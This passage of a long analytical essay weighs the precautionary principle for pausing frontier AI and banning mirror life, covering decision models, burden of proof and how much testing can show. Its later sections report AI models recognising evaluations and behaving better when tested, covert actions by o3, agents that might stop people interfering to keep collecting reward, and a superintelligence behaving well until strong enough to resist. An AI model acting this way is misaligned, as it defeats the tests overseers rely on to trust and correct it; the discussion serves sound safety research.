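The results are sensitive to how much people care about the distant future. When Bostrom values each year of life 3% less than the year before, living for 1,400 years becomes much less attractive. If the risk starts at 50% and 1% of it is removed each year, this discounting raises the best wait from zero to 29 years.

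A simplification in the model also makes waiting look worse than it is. In the version without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*),

where *m₀* is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, *m₁* is the rate with it, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. To give everyone an average of 40 more years, Bostrom sets *m₀* at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, for young and old alike. But 2.5% of eight billion is 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, his figures recommend launching once the risk is down to about 19%. With the actual death rate of about 0.8%, the formula recommends waiting until it is about 6%. Starting from a risk of 20%, the wait then grows from eight months to about 11 years. The true answer would be slightly shorter, because people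 alive today would grow older and die faster during such a long wait.

Bostrom's more elaborate versions allow safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system to study. In these versions, the best policy is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before release, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests, the best policy is to decide based on the results instead of setting a launch date in advance. This result supports the kind of conditional pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed, but it assumes that developers could study a superintelligence safely before releasing it, which Yudkowsky doubts.

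Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom is more guarded and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He deliberately left out future generations, though his own 2003 argument implies that they could outweigh everything else. His paper is a good answer to the claim that no risk to people now alive could ever be worth taking, but it is much less useful as a guide to how long a pause should last.

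### How much extra wealth is worth

Besides lengthening lives, AI could make people much richer, and Jones asks how much risk of extinction that would justify. His answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called gamma (γ). If γ is 1, each doubling of someone's spending adds the same amount to their wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, only a quarter as much.

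In Jones's simplest model, AI makes spending grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Society should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times what a person spends in a year, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth around $250,000 and spending is around $40,000 per person, a ratio of about six, which is below that threshold.

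If γ is 1, Americans would have to become 55 times richer before they valued a year of life at ten times their spending. That would take 40 years of using the AI, with about a one in three chance of extinction over that time. If γ is 2, they would need to become only 57% richer, so they would stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk would be only five, and they should not use the AI at all for either value of γ.

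In Jones's second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting under three assumptions about what AI offers if it goes well. In the middle column, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Value of γ | 10% yearly growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth, same death rate |
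|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Two people who agree that the risk is 10%, and that AI would bring fast growth but no medical benefits, could therefore disagree about whether to build it only because they value extra wealth differently. Jones considers values of γ above 1 more reasonable, because at 1 or below, any chance of infinite wealth, however small, would justify risking everyone's life. Above 1, even unlimited wealth is worth only a small risk. Longer life is worth much more, because its value doesn't diminish the way the value of extra wealth does.

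In this model, giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also lengthens lives. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls, because there is a longer future to lose. With infinite wealth and γ at 2, it drops from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, it rises from about 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

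That second result seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because Jones and Bostrom make different comparisons. Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so people who refuse the gamble give up longer lives forever. Bostrom compares having the benefits sooner with having them later, so waiting loses only a few years of them. Jones recognises this and says it may be best to delay until nobody can reduce the risk any further. His high figures are therefore an argument against a permanent ban, but have little bearing on a temporary pause.

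### Learning while adoption is slow

Most regulators will have to decide how widely people should use a new technology without knowing how harmful it is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model this problem with an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a faster-improving new one. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, some industries that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

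As time passes without a disaster, people can become more confident that there won't be one. For example, suppose they start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that if it is, the danger has about a 10% chance of becoming apparent each year. After ten years without trouble, they should put the chance that it is disastrous at about 27%. The best policy is therefore to start with a few industries where the possible damage is small, and to expand faster only once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

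Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the possible damage is large, society should often adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. Such a technology can do more damage if it goes wrong, and its benefits grow so much over time that a short delay matters less. This weakens the common argument that AI is too valuable to delay.

Companies will tend to adopt a new technology too quickly if other people bear part of the damage. According to Acemoglu and Lensman, a single rule for every industry can help but generally won't fully correct this, while taxes set separately for each industry could. If such taxes aren't possible, governments could still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous uses until the risk is low enough.

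This supports slow adoption more than a complete halt. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed however few industries use the technology, which Thierer and More would reject. Gans assumes that people learn by using it, so he favours moving faster. He is probably closer to the truth about faults in a medical chatbot, which turn up when patients start asking it questions. But a superintelligence might behave well until it was strong enough to resist, so years of successful use could make people more confident without making them any safer.

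The model is about the use of AI, whereas campaigners mostly want to stop its development. A government could keep AI out of hospitals and power stations while a laboratory kept building more capable systems. If the main danger is losing control of a system inside the company that made it, slow adoption elsewhere would do little to prevent that.

### The benefits a pause in biology would give up

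A broad moratorium on synthetic biology would sacrifice far more benefits than a ban on mirror organisms alone. Engineered microbes have made human insulin for people with diabetes since 1982, and a strict moratorium then could have kept it off the market. If met, the 2012 demand for a ban on altering the human genome could have blocked the first medicine based on CRISPR gene editing, which edits patients' own blood-forming cells. British regulators approved it in 2023 for sickle-cell disease and another inherited blood disorder.

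The promised benefits of a new technology don't always arrive. Scientists engineered yeast to make the main ingredient of an important malaria drug, and the French company Sanofi began producing it on a large scale in 2013. Farmers were already growing sweet wormwood, a plant that contains the same ingredient, and the plant version became so cheap that Sanofi made none of its own in 2015. A moratorium would have harmed malaria patients much less than supporters of the yeast might have predicted.

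A ban on mirror organisms would take away no existing treatment, only the possibility of making large mirror-image drugs more cheaply.

Suppose, for illustration, that mirror cells would avert 10,000 deaths a year and the rest of synthetic biology would avert a million. A ban on mirror cells would break even if each year of it reduced the chance of extinction by one in 800,000. Extending the ban to the rest of synthetic biology would have to reduce that chance by a further one in 8,000 each year. The wider ban is much harder to justify, because the yeast and bacteria that make most of these products have no plausible way to cause extinction. If other parts of biology pose such a danger, governments can restrict those too without stopping insulin production.

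## Whether the principle gives consistent advice

A ban that stopped insulin production would kill people it was meant to protect. Sunstein argues from cases like this that the strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". He reasons that if regulators must stop anything that might do serious harm, they can't allow a technology, forbid it or choose a policy in between, because each of those choices might do such harm too.

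The strong principle forbids advanced AI because it might cause extinction, but it would also forbid a pause, because a pandemic might then strike that a more capable AI could have helped to stop. Slowing down would be no better, since it leaves people partly exposed to both dangers. The problem is worse for a halt to all synthetic biology, because vaccine designers use many of the same tools as the people who engineer microbes.

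Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, applies Sunstein's objection to AI and concludes that nobody can yet judge whether AI's harms would be worse than the loss of its benefits. That may be too pessimistic, because people can be very unsure about two dangers and still have good reason to think one is much bigger.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, trust nature more than technology, fear whatever comes easily to mind, ignore how unlikely a disaster is, and forget the side effects of regulation. Some of this surely applies to AI. If someone dies of a disease that a paused AI would have cured, the death looks like bad luck instead of a result of policy. But the same habits can also make people worry too little about human extinction, because it has never happened and so doesn't come easily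 to mind.

The economist Alan Randall, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that Sunstein assumes, without saying so, that any risk triggers the principle and that acting and not acting are about equally risky. The Wingspread statement does apply to any threat of harm, so Sunstein's objection works well against it. But the demand for a pause on AI is based only on the threat of extinction or something comparable. To argue that the same reasoning also counts against a pause, a critic has to show that pausing could lead to something just as bad.

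### A decision table for a pause

The table below compares pausing AI with continuing in three possible situations. The numbers are invented and show how good or bad each outcome is.

| | Developers keep control, and no severe pandemic occurs | Developers lose control of AI | A pandemic occurs that only more advanced AI could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Faster progress (10) | Extinction (−100) | AI stops the pandemic (10) |
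| Pause | Slower progress (0) | Slower progress (0) | Hundreds of millions die (−20) |

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the worst outcome is −20 for pausing and −100 for continuing, so maximin favours pausing. But if the pandemic would kill everyone, the worst outcome of both options is −100, and maximin gives no reason to pause. Breaking the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes favours continuing, which scores 10 against 0 for pausing.

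Some economists prefer a rule called minimax regret, because it gives some weight to benefits that people give up. Regret is the gap between an outcome and the best that was possible in the same situation. In the table, the largest regret is 30 for pausing and 100 for continuing, so this rule also favours the pause. If the pandemic would kill everyone, the largest regret for pausing rises to 110, and the rule favours continuing.

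The case for a pause therefore works only if the worst realistic outcome of pausing is much less bad than extinction. Natural diseases probably would not cause human extinction. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and if disease had had a one in 10,000 chance of wiping them out each year, their chance of lasting this long would have been about one in ten trillion. An engineered pathogen could be much worse, but continuing to develop AI would not remove that danger, because more capable AI might also help somebody make one. A pause of a few years on new models would also leave people exposed to far fewer disasters than a permanent ban.

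If governments stopped all synthetic biology, the bottom row would be worse, because that would also remove some of the best existing tools for making vaccines. If they banned only mirror life, the worst entry in that row would be the loss of some possible medicines.

We can always imagine a precaution causing a catastrophe. A pause on advanced AI, for example, might prevent the creation of a superintelligence that alone could save humanity from some undiscovered cosmic danger. The philosopher Neil Manson, whose argument Turner and Hartzell summarise, compares this problem to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because of what they stand to win or lose in an afterlife. Critics replied that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason. Similarly, if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, the mere possibility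 that the precaution leads to catastrophe is enough to forbid it.

Manson's comparison is a good answer to someone who says only that AI might conceivably kill everyone, but it is weaker against someone who can explain how AI might do so and point to agents that have already deceived their testers. There is no comparable evidence for the undiscovered cosmic danger.

### Peterson's formal argument

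In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), the philosopher Martin Peterson claims to prove that the principle conflicts with other basic rules of rational choice. He concludes that no version of it can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes.

His argument uses a deliberately weak version of the principle, which he thinks every supporter should accept. Under this version, if two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, people should prefer the one less likely to do so, provided that neither probability is negligible and the difference between them is large enough.

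Peterson also assumes that if an option becomes less likely to have the best outcome, some reduction in its chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for that. Suppose one research plan has a 3% chance of causing extinction and a good chance of curing cancer, while a second has a 2% chance of causing extinction but is less likely to produce the cure. If the lower risk exactly makes up for the lower chance of a cure, the two plans are equally good. But Peterson's version of the principle implies that the safer plan is better, which contradicts this.

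Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the logic but rejects three of the premises:

- Peterson assumes that people can list the possible outcomes. Many supporters think the principle matters most when they can't, as with the chemicals that turned out to damage the ozone layer.
- The trade-off assumption begs the question. Supporters often believe that some outcomes are so bad that no benefit could make up for them.
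- Peterson compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. An option with a single 3% route to disaster could therefore count as worse than one with ten separate 2% routes.

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves a version of the theorem that avoids much of this. It covers options with only one catastrophic outcome each. People only have to accept one case in which a clearly riskier option is still permissible, and they don't have to be able to rank every outcome or compare every probability.

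Few people would give up electricity forever to cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9%. A supporter of the principle could reply that this reduction is too small to count, but would then have to say how large a reduction does count and whether any sacrifice would be too great to achieve it. Peterson's argument therefore succeeds against a rule that always rejects the option with the higher risk of catastrophe. Supporters of a pause don't need such a rule, because they can argue that the danger from AI outweighs the benefits lost to this particular pause.

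### Four ways to repair the principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner keeps maximin but limits when people should use it. He imagines a choice between two options. One leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours the second option, and most people who knew nothing about the odds would agree. If they knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, some might reasonably choose the first. Gardiner borrows three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and adds the last one below:

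- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
- The people deciding care fairly little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject have outcomes they could not accept.
- The threats they consider are realistic.

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, uses a different trigger: people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could lead to catastrophe. Precautions must also be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing less costly precautions over more costly ones. An AI pause would fail the consistency test if there were a plausible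 mechanism by which the pause itself could lead to a comparable catastrophe.

Sunstein (2006) offers his own repair of the principle in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, arguing that it makes sense to take precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible. He writes that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected harm of a catastrophe, and that politicians may delay because the burdens of acting come at once and the benefits much later. He also distinguishes risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't.

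*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) applies this to AI. If regulators know at least a range for a rule's benefits, they may be able to decide without exact probabilities. A rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Sunstein sees serious problems with maximin, even when regulators know nothing about the probabilities, if removing the worst case would be very costly or risky, would sacrifice large benefits or possible "miracles", or would create new uncertain risks. He leaves the problem unsolved and ends with what he calls a "mildly desperate" request for help.

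The fourth and most demanding repair reserves the principle for ruin, meaning harm that is both irreversible and able to spread through a whole system. The risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb, with Read and colleagues, proposed it in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They recommend ordinary risk management for harm that stays local, and so reject the charge of paralysis. The principle wouldn't stop anyone from crossing the road, for example, because a fatal mistake there doesn't kill the rest of humanity.

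Small risks of ruin add up when people keep taking them. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A yearly risk of 0.1% leaves about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years. Likewise, ten successive generations of AI with a 1% risk each would carry a total risk of nearly 10%.

Ruin eventually becomes almost certain only if the annual risk doesn't fall quickly enough. If the risk starts at 0.1% and halves every year, the total over all future years is only about 0.2%. A supporter of continued development could accept this arithmetic and argue that a short dangerous period is worthwhile if it leads to a much safer one.

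Taleb and colleagues also argue that extinction does infinite harm because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. But if some risk of extinction remains during a pause, the expected harm of pausing is infinite too, and we can't tell which option is worse by comparing expected harms. We could instead always choose the option with the lower probability of ruin, but then Peterson's theorem becomes a problem again. The argument is more convincing without the infinity, as a warning against repeatedly risking harm that people can't recover from.

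### The repairs applied to three proposals

All four repaired versions support a ban on mirror life, but they differ on the broader proposals:

| Version | Stop frontier AI | Stop all synthetic biology | Ban mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardiner's conditions | Yes, if people care little about the gains they would give up | No | Yes |
| Steel's consistency and efficiency | Yes, if a pause brings no comparable danger and cheaper measures would fail | No | Yes |
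| Sunstein's catastrophic harm principle | No clear answer | No | Yes |
| Ruin | Yes, if a loss of control could be global and permanent | No, but severe limits on releasing organisms | Yes |

Gardiner's condition about gains is the hardest to meet for AI, because some people, such as the parents of a child with an incurable disease, care a great deal about what AI might achieve. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition as requiring only that some outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh. A pause on AI would then meet the condition, but its supporters would have to reject all trade-offs between extinction and other things. A more plausible argument is that a temporary pause delays most of the gains without destroying them, so people give up less than they might think. This argument supports a short pause much more strongly than an indefinite one.

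Whether a pause meets Steel's requirements depends on what it would do. It would fail the consistency requirement if it made a catastrophic pandemic much harder to survive, or if it simply gave the lead to a more reckless developer. The efficiency requirement favours Amodei's slower pace if that would reduce the danger as much as a full stop. People who think no known method could control a superintelligence will reply that slowing down would not work, so it doesn't matter that it would sacrifice less.

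Sunstein's three reservations all apply to a halt on AI, which would be expensive, might sacrifice miracles, and would bring uncertain risks of its own. Anyone using his principle therefore has to weigh the dangers on both sides before choosing a remedy. The reservations don't prove that governments should let developers continue, because the catastrophe that worries him is still possible.

Taleb and colleagues do not discuss a pause on AI, but their test would probably support one. An AI system that copied itself across the internet and resisted removal could do global and irreversible harm. They would also be unpersuaded by the argument that people need AI to protect them from pandemics. They say that promoting genetically modified crops as necessary to prevent famine is like urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. The comparison is fair if safer solutions exist. Some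 do exist for pandemics, such as better disease monitoring and ordinary vaccine research, but nobody knows whether they would be enough against the worst engineered pathogens.

The case for stopping all synthetic biology fails mainly because it treats very different organisms alike. Insulin-making microbes in a steel tank have no plausible way to end civilisation, and diabetics need the insulin. Taleb and colleagues come closest to supporting a broad halt. They want severe limits on genetically modified organisms because modified plants can crossbreed with wild ones and because most people eat the crops. But they don't apply the principle to vaccines, and contained factory production looks more like the local hazards they leave to ordinary risk management.

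Even for crops, the fact that an organism can spread is not enough to show that it could cause ruin. Cultivated maize hardly survives without farmers, and a gene that spreads widely may still do little damage. Years without a disaster can't prove a technology safe, but anyone who warns of a disaster still needs to give some account of how it would happen.

For mirror life, biologists have given such an account, and the gains from building a mirror cell are small and speculative. The result depends mainly on the premise that mirror bacteria could survive in nature. If scientists showed convincingly that they could not, the threat would no longer be realistic, and none of the four versions would require a ban.

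### How likely a catastrophe must be

Each repair excludes far-fetched catastrophes, but none sets a numerical threshold for how probable a catastrophe must be. Gardiner requires threats to be realistic, Steel requires a scientifically plausible mechanism, and Taleb and colleagues speak of "genuine" risks of ruin. Turner and Hartzell call this the threshold problem. If the threshold is too low, almost any activity triggers the principle, and if it is too high, the principle applies only after scientists have gathered the evidence it was supposed to do without.

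Regulators sometimes ignore risks below a fixed probability, but a fixed limit is easy to evade by dividing an activity into small parts. Suppose each of 10,000 experiments has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a global catastrophe. If regulators ignored risks of that size, they would approve every experiment, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. They should apply any limit to a whole research programme or series of AI models rather than to each step.

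The bioethicist David Resnik avoids numbers and asks whether a threat is plausible, using criteria such as whether it fits existing knowledge and whether anything similar has happened before. This test is good for excluding fantasies, but it doesn't tell a government how much to give up to avoid a plausible threat. A worldwide halt to AI needs a stronger case than a ban on an organism that nobody has made.

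The threshold should therefore be lower when the precaution requires giving up little. But a government that sets the threshold this way is already doing cost-benefit analysis, and may not need a separate precautionary principle. *Gain-of-Function Research* reports that Steve Clarke raised this doubt about precautionary rules for dangerous biology, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already accounts for plausible, serious risks. The philosopher Greg Bognar similarly argues that people could treat every unknown outcome as equally likely, choose the option with the best average result, and reach the same decision as they would using Gardiner's version.

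Bognar's method gives each possibility an equal chance, so its results depend too much on how people describe the possibilities, even when the facts about AI stay the same. If people list two outcomes, that AI kills everyone or that it doesn't, the chance of extinction is one in two. If they list three, that AI kills everyone, transforms the economy or falls short of commercial expectations, the chance is one in three.

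Stewart explores a better role for precaution, in which people consider trade-offs first and then use precaution to choose between the remaining options. They start with the range of probabilities that the evidence allows and keep any option that is best under at least one probability in that range. If more than one option is left, they can choose the one with the least bad worst case. A poorly chosen range can lead to poor advice, so a probability should count only if someone can defend it with an argument or evidence.

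In the earlier example that counted only people now alive, a one-year pause on AI had to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to break even. Someone who thinks the reduction could be anywhere from 0.1 to 2 points can defend either pausing or continuing development, so precaution favours the pause as long as its worst case is less bad than that of continuing. If their whole range lies below 0.4 points, continuing is the better choice. For the ban on mirror cells, the break-even reduction was only one in 800,000 a year, and it is hard to be confident that the danger is smaller than that once such cells can be built.

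## Who must prove what, and whether safety can be proved

When the size of a danger is uncertain, the outcome often depends on who has to prove their case. The Wingspread statement puts the burden of proof on the developer. A workable rule must also specify what the developer has to show, how strong the evidence must be, and who judges it.

These details can matter more than who bears the burden of proof. Suppose an AI company bears it and has to show that its model probably won't explain how to make one particular nerve agent, with the company's own staff judging the evidence. It could finish within a week. If the same company had to convince a sceptical regulator, beyond reasonable doubt, that the model could never escape human control, it might never finish.

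### Approving what is dangerous and blocking what is safe

A regulator can mistakenly approve something dangerous or block something safe. When the evidence is unclear, the burden of proof determines which mistake is more common.

Suppose companies propose 1,000 new products, of which 20 are dangerous, and studies show clearly whether 600 of them are safe. If the other 400 are typical, eight of those are dangerous. All 400 go on sale if critics have to prove danger, but none do if companies have to prove safety, so the public avoids the eight dangerous products and loses 392 safe ones. Requiring proof of safety does better only if a dangerous product does more than 49 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Better studies reduce the losses under either rule. If they gave a clear answer for 900 products, only two dangerous ones and 98 safe ones would remain in doubt.

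The same reasoning gives a standard of proof. If a safe product would bring a benefit *B* and a dangerous one would do harm *H*, blocking is better on average when the chance that a product is dangerous is above *B*/(*B* + *H*). This threshold is 2% if the harm is 49 times the benefit, and about one in a million if the harm is a million times the benefit. A developer would need extremely good evidence to show that a product was below the second threshold.

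### Drugs, aircraft and chemicals

American drug law shows how much the default matters. Under a 1938 law, companies had to send safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but they could sell a drug after 60 days if the agency did not object. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly asking for more data, while the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. Congress changed the default in 1962. A new drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it, and the company has to show that it is both safe and effective. The company usually tests the drug on a few dozen volunteers, then hundreds, and often several thousand patients.

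Regulators in the United States and Europe require aircraft makers to show that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a prototype for that long, so engineers test the parts and use the results to calculate how often the whole system would fail. If two systems each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, provided nothing makes them fail together.

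Such calculations can go wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could make the software push the aircraft's nose down, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The American regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work.

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, has an article headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year has to register it and supply information about its hazards, and larger amounts require more tests. This duty to provide data is weaker than a duty to prove safety. Officials generally have to show an unacceptable risk before they restrict a substance. The law reverses that burden for some of the most worrying chemicals, and companies need permission to keep using them.

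Drug and aircraft makers can meet a demanding standard because they test a particular product for a particular use. They can repeat the test many times, and regulators can withdraw a bad drug or ground a bad aircraft before the harm spreads far. Chemicals are harder to prove safe because people encounter them in many combinations and some persist for decades. That is probably one reason the law on chemicals requires data rather than proof of safety.

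### How many clean tests would be enough

If tests are independent and each has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so *n* tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of no failures would have been less than 5%.

If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, that shows only that its failure rate is probably below 1%. To show that the rate is probably below one in a million, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test fails. Showing that an aircraft meets the aviation standard of one failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flight for one aircraft.

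An AI company can easily run three million automated tests, but they may not be independent trials. If they are all rewordings of the same few questions, they provide little more evidence than those few questions would. The company also has to recognise failures when they occur. If its reviewers miss half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. This is a realistic worry, because Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity tests missed an entire incident.

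The bound is also a rate per test, so even a low rate can mean many failures for a popular model. If people send a model 100 million requests a day and it fails on one in a million, it fails 100 times a day. That is tolerable when a failure means a rude answer, but not when it could mean permanently losing control of the system.

### What a passed test shows about an AI

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the conditions the system will later operate in. For a general-purpose AI model, those conditions keep changing as users find new tasks for it, developers connect it to new tools, and it interacts with other AI agents. Tests of a single OpenAI agent, for instance, would have revealed little about what hundreds of them did together to Hugging Face.

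The calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. That assumption is less secure for a language model than for an aircraft engine, because a language model can sometimes distinguish a test from ordinary use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then.

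A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research trained the model o3 to stop taking covert actions, and in tests the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

Michael Cohen, with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, drew a stronger conclusion in *Science* in 2024 about agents trained to plan over long periods to collect a reward. A sufficiently capable agent might find that the surest way to keep collecting its reward is to stop people from interfering. If its developers test for this where the agent can do no real harm, an agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well, so passing is weak evidence that it is safe. Giving the agent a real opportunity to take control would be informative, but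 a failure could be the disaster the developers wanted to prevent.

Cohen and his co-authors therefore proposed that governments should forbid companies from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and control the resources needed to build them. A developer of such an agent could not meet the burden of proof by testing it.

Testers already face a mild version of this choice, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it gave Claude Mythos 5 real internet access. But today's agents are much less careful than the ones in Cohen's argument. Claude models misbehaved even when they had been told they were in a simulation.

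Tests catch many problems, but a failed test is much more informative than a passed one. OpenAI had good reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra when it failed, but a pass would not have shown that the model was safe. Critics who have the burden of proving danger can therefore use a failed test as evidence, while developers who have the burden of proving safety need more than a pass.

Researchers can get some of that extra evidence from inside the model. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Testers can use this method to check whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising the test, as long as they can find the right signals.

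### Testing mirror life without making it

Mirror life presents nearly the same problem, because the decisive test of whether a mirror bacterium could spread through nature would be to make one and release it, which nobody should do. Testing it in a sealed laboratory would be safer but less informative, since a bacterium that infected mice in a cage might still starve in soil. Laboratories also have accidents. In 2004, workers at a Beijing laboratory caught the SARS virus and passed it to other people.

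Biologists can safely learn more about mirror bacteria by testing immune cells on isolated mirror molecules and by measuring how fast ordinary bacteria grow on food with no handedness. The laws of chemistry treat mirror images alike, for all practical purposes, so a mirror bacterium should grow on that food about as fast as its ordinary counterpart.

A mirror organism could cause a catastrophe only if it found enough food, avoided predators and got past immune systems. Strong evidence against any one of these would greatly weaken the case for a ban, so a proponent of mirror cells could in principle meet the burden of proof without making any. AI developers used to have an equally simple argument, that their models weren't capable enough to do much damage, but it gets weaker with each new generation of models.

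### Whether full proof is impossible

Some people, most famously the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, think that no amount of research will prove a superintelligence safe. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he writes that sufficient safety and security "may not be obtainable for complex software products" even in principle. He uses the term "AI safety skeptic" for someone who accepts that AI is dangerous but doubts that anyone can make it safe.

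In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the scholar Tamlyn Hunt describes a later paper by Yampolskiy. By Hunt's account, Yampolskiy argues that people can't fully understand how present AI systems work or predict what they will do, and that both will get harder as the systems improve, so any safeguard will work only with some probability. Hunt adds that this isn't good enough, because a superintelligence would find and exploit even a tiny hole.

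If they are right, a pause "until proved safe" would last forever. PauseAI openly accepts that possibility. Hunt asks only for a pause while people debate AI safety, which is odd, because debate can't produce a proof that is impossible.

The claim is convincing if proof means certainty. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that no general method can check every possible computer program for a given kind of behaviour. But engineers can choose to build programs they can check, and no regulator asks for certainty about aircraft. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told Hunt that "there is no 'perfect' in the real world", only "good enough" and "not good enough".

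Hunt's point about tiny holes is harder to answer. A low failure rate is reassuring when failures happen by chance, but much less so when a capable system is looking for the weakness. A lock that opens to one key in a million will almost always stop someone who picks up a key at random, but it won't stop a thief who can quickly try them all.

Yampolskiy himself told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to 2%. Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely. Neither figure comes from a calculation, and the gap between them shows how little anyone knows. But even a 2% chance of success would be far too low to justify building a superintelligence, so Yampolskiy needs to show only that developers are nowhere near making one safe, not that doing so is strictly impossible.

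### Safety cases, formal proofs and risk limits

A safety case requires less than certainty and lets outsiders look for the weakest step in the developer's argument. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several arguments an AI developer could make, including that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent it from causing one, and that it is trustworthy enough to behave well without safeguards.

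The first kind of argument is the easiest to test, but it is ceasing to work as models become more capable. For Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic had to rely on safeguards instead. A superintelligence would need an argument of the third kind, and nobody has yet made a convincing one.

A safety case also depends on someone reading it critically. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case, which should have exposed the danger, had been little more than a paperwork exercise. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June calls for something similar, a risk report every six months that outsiders can follow and criticise, but Anthropic admits that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist."

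Formal proof is more ambitious. David Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and others proposed in 2024 that developers should write a mathematical model of the world, specify what counts as safe, and prove that the AI's actions will stay within that specification. Formal proof works for small systems. Researchers have proved that the core of an operating system, several thousand lines of code, does what its specification requires. Others have proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that have 300 artificial neurons each.

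Proving that a frontier model is safe is hard because the model has billions of parameters and acts in a world that nobody can describe completely. AI is now very good at proving theorems, so writing the proofs may soon be the easy part. But someone would still have to define harm to people mathematically, and a valid proof based on the wrong definition would not protect people. For the next few years, formal proof is more useful for securing the computers around an AI than for guaranteeing that the AI itself is safe.

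A third possibility is to agree on a maximum acceptable risk. Britain's safety regulator treats one in 10,000 a year as the highest tolerable risk of death that a large industrial plant, such as a nuclear power station, can impose on a member of the public. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, or 100 times that limit. If governments applied this limit to AI and accepted his estimate, they would have to stop development now.

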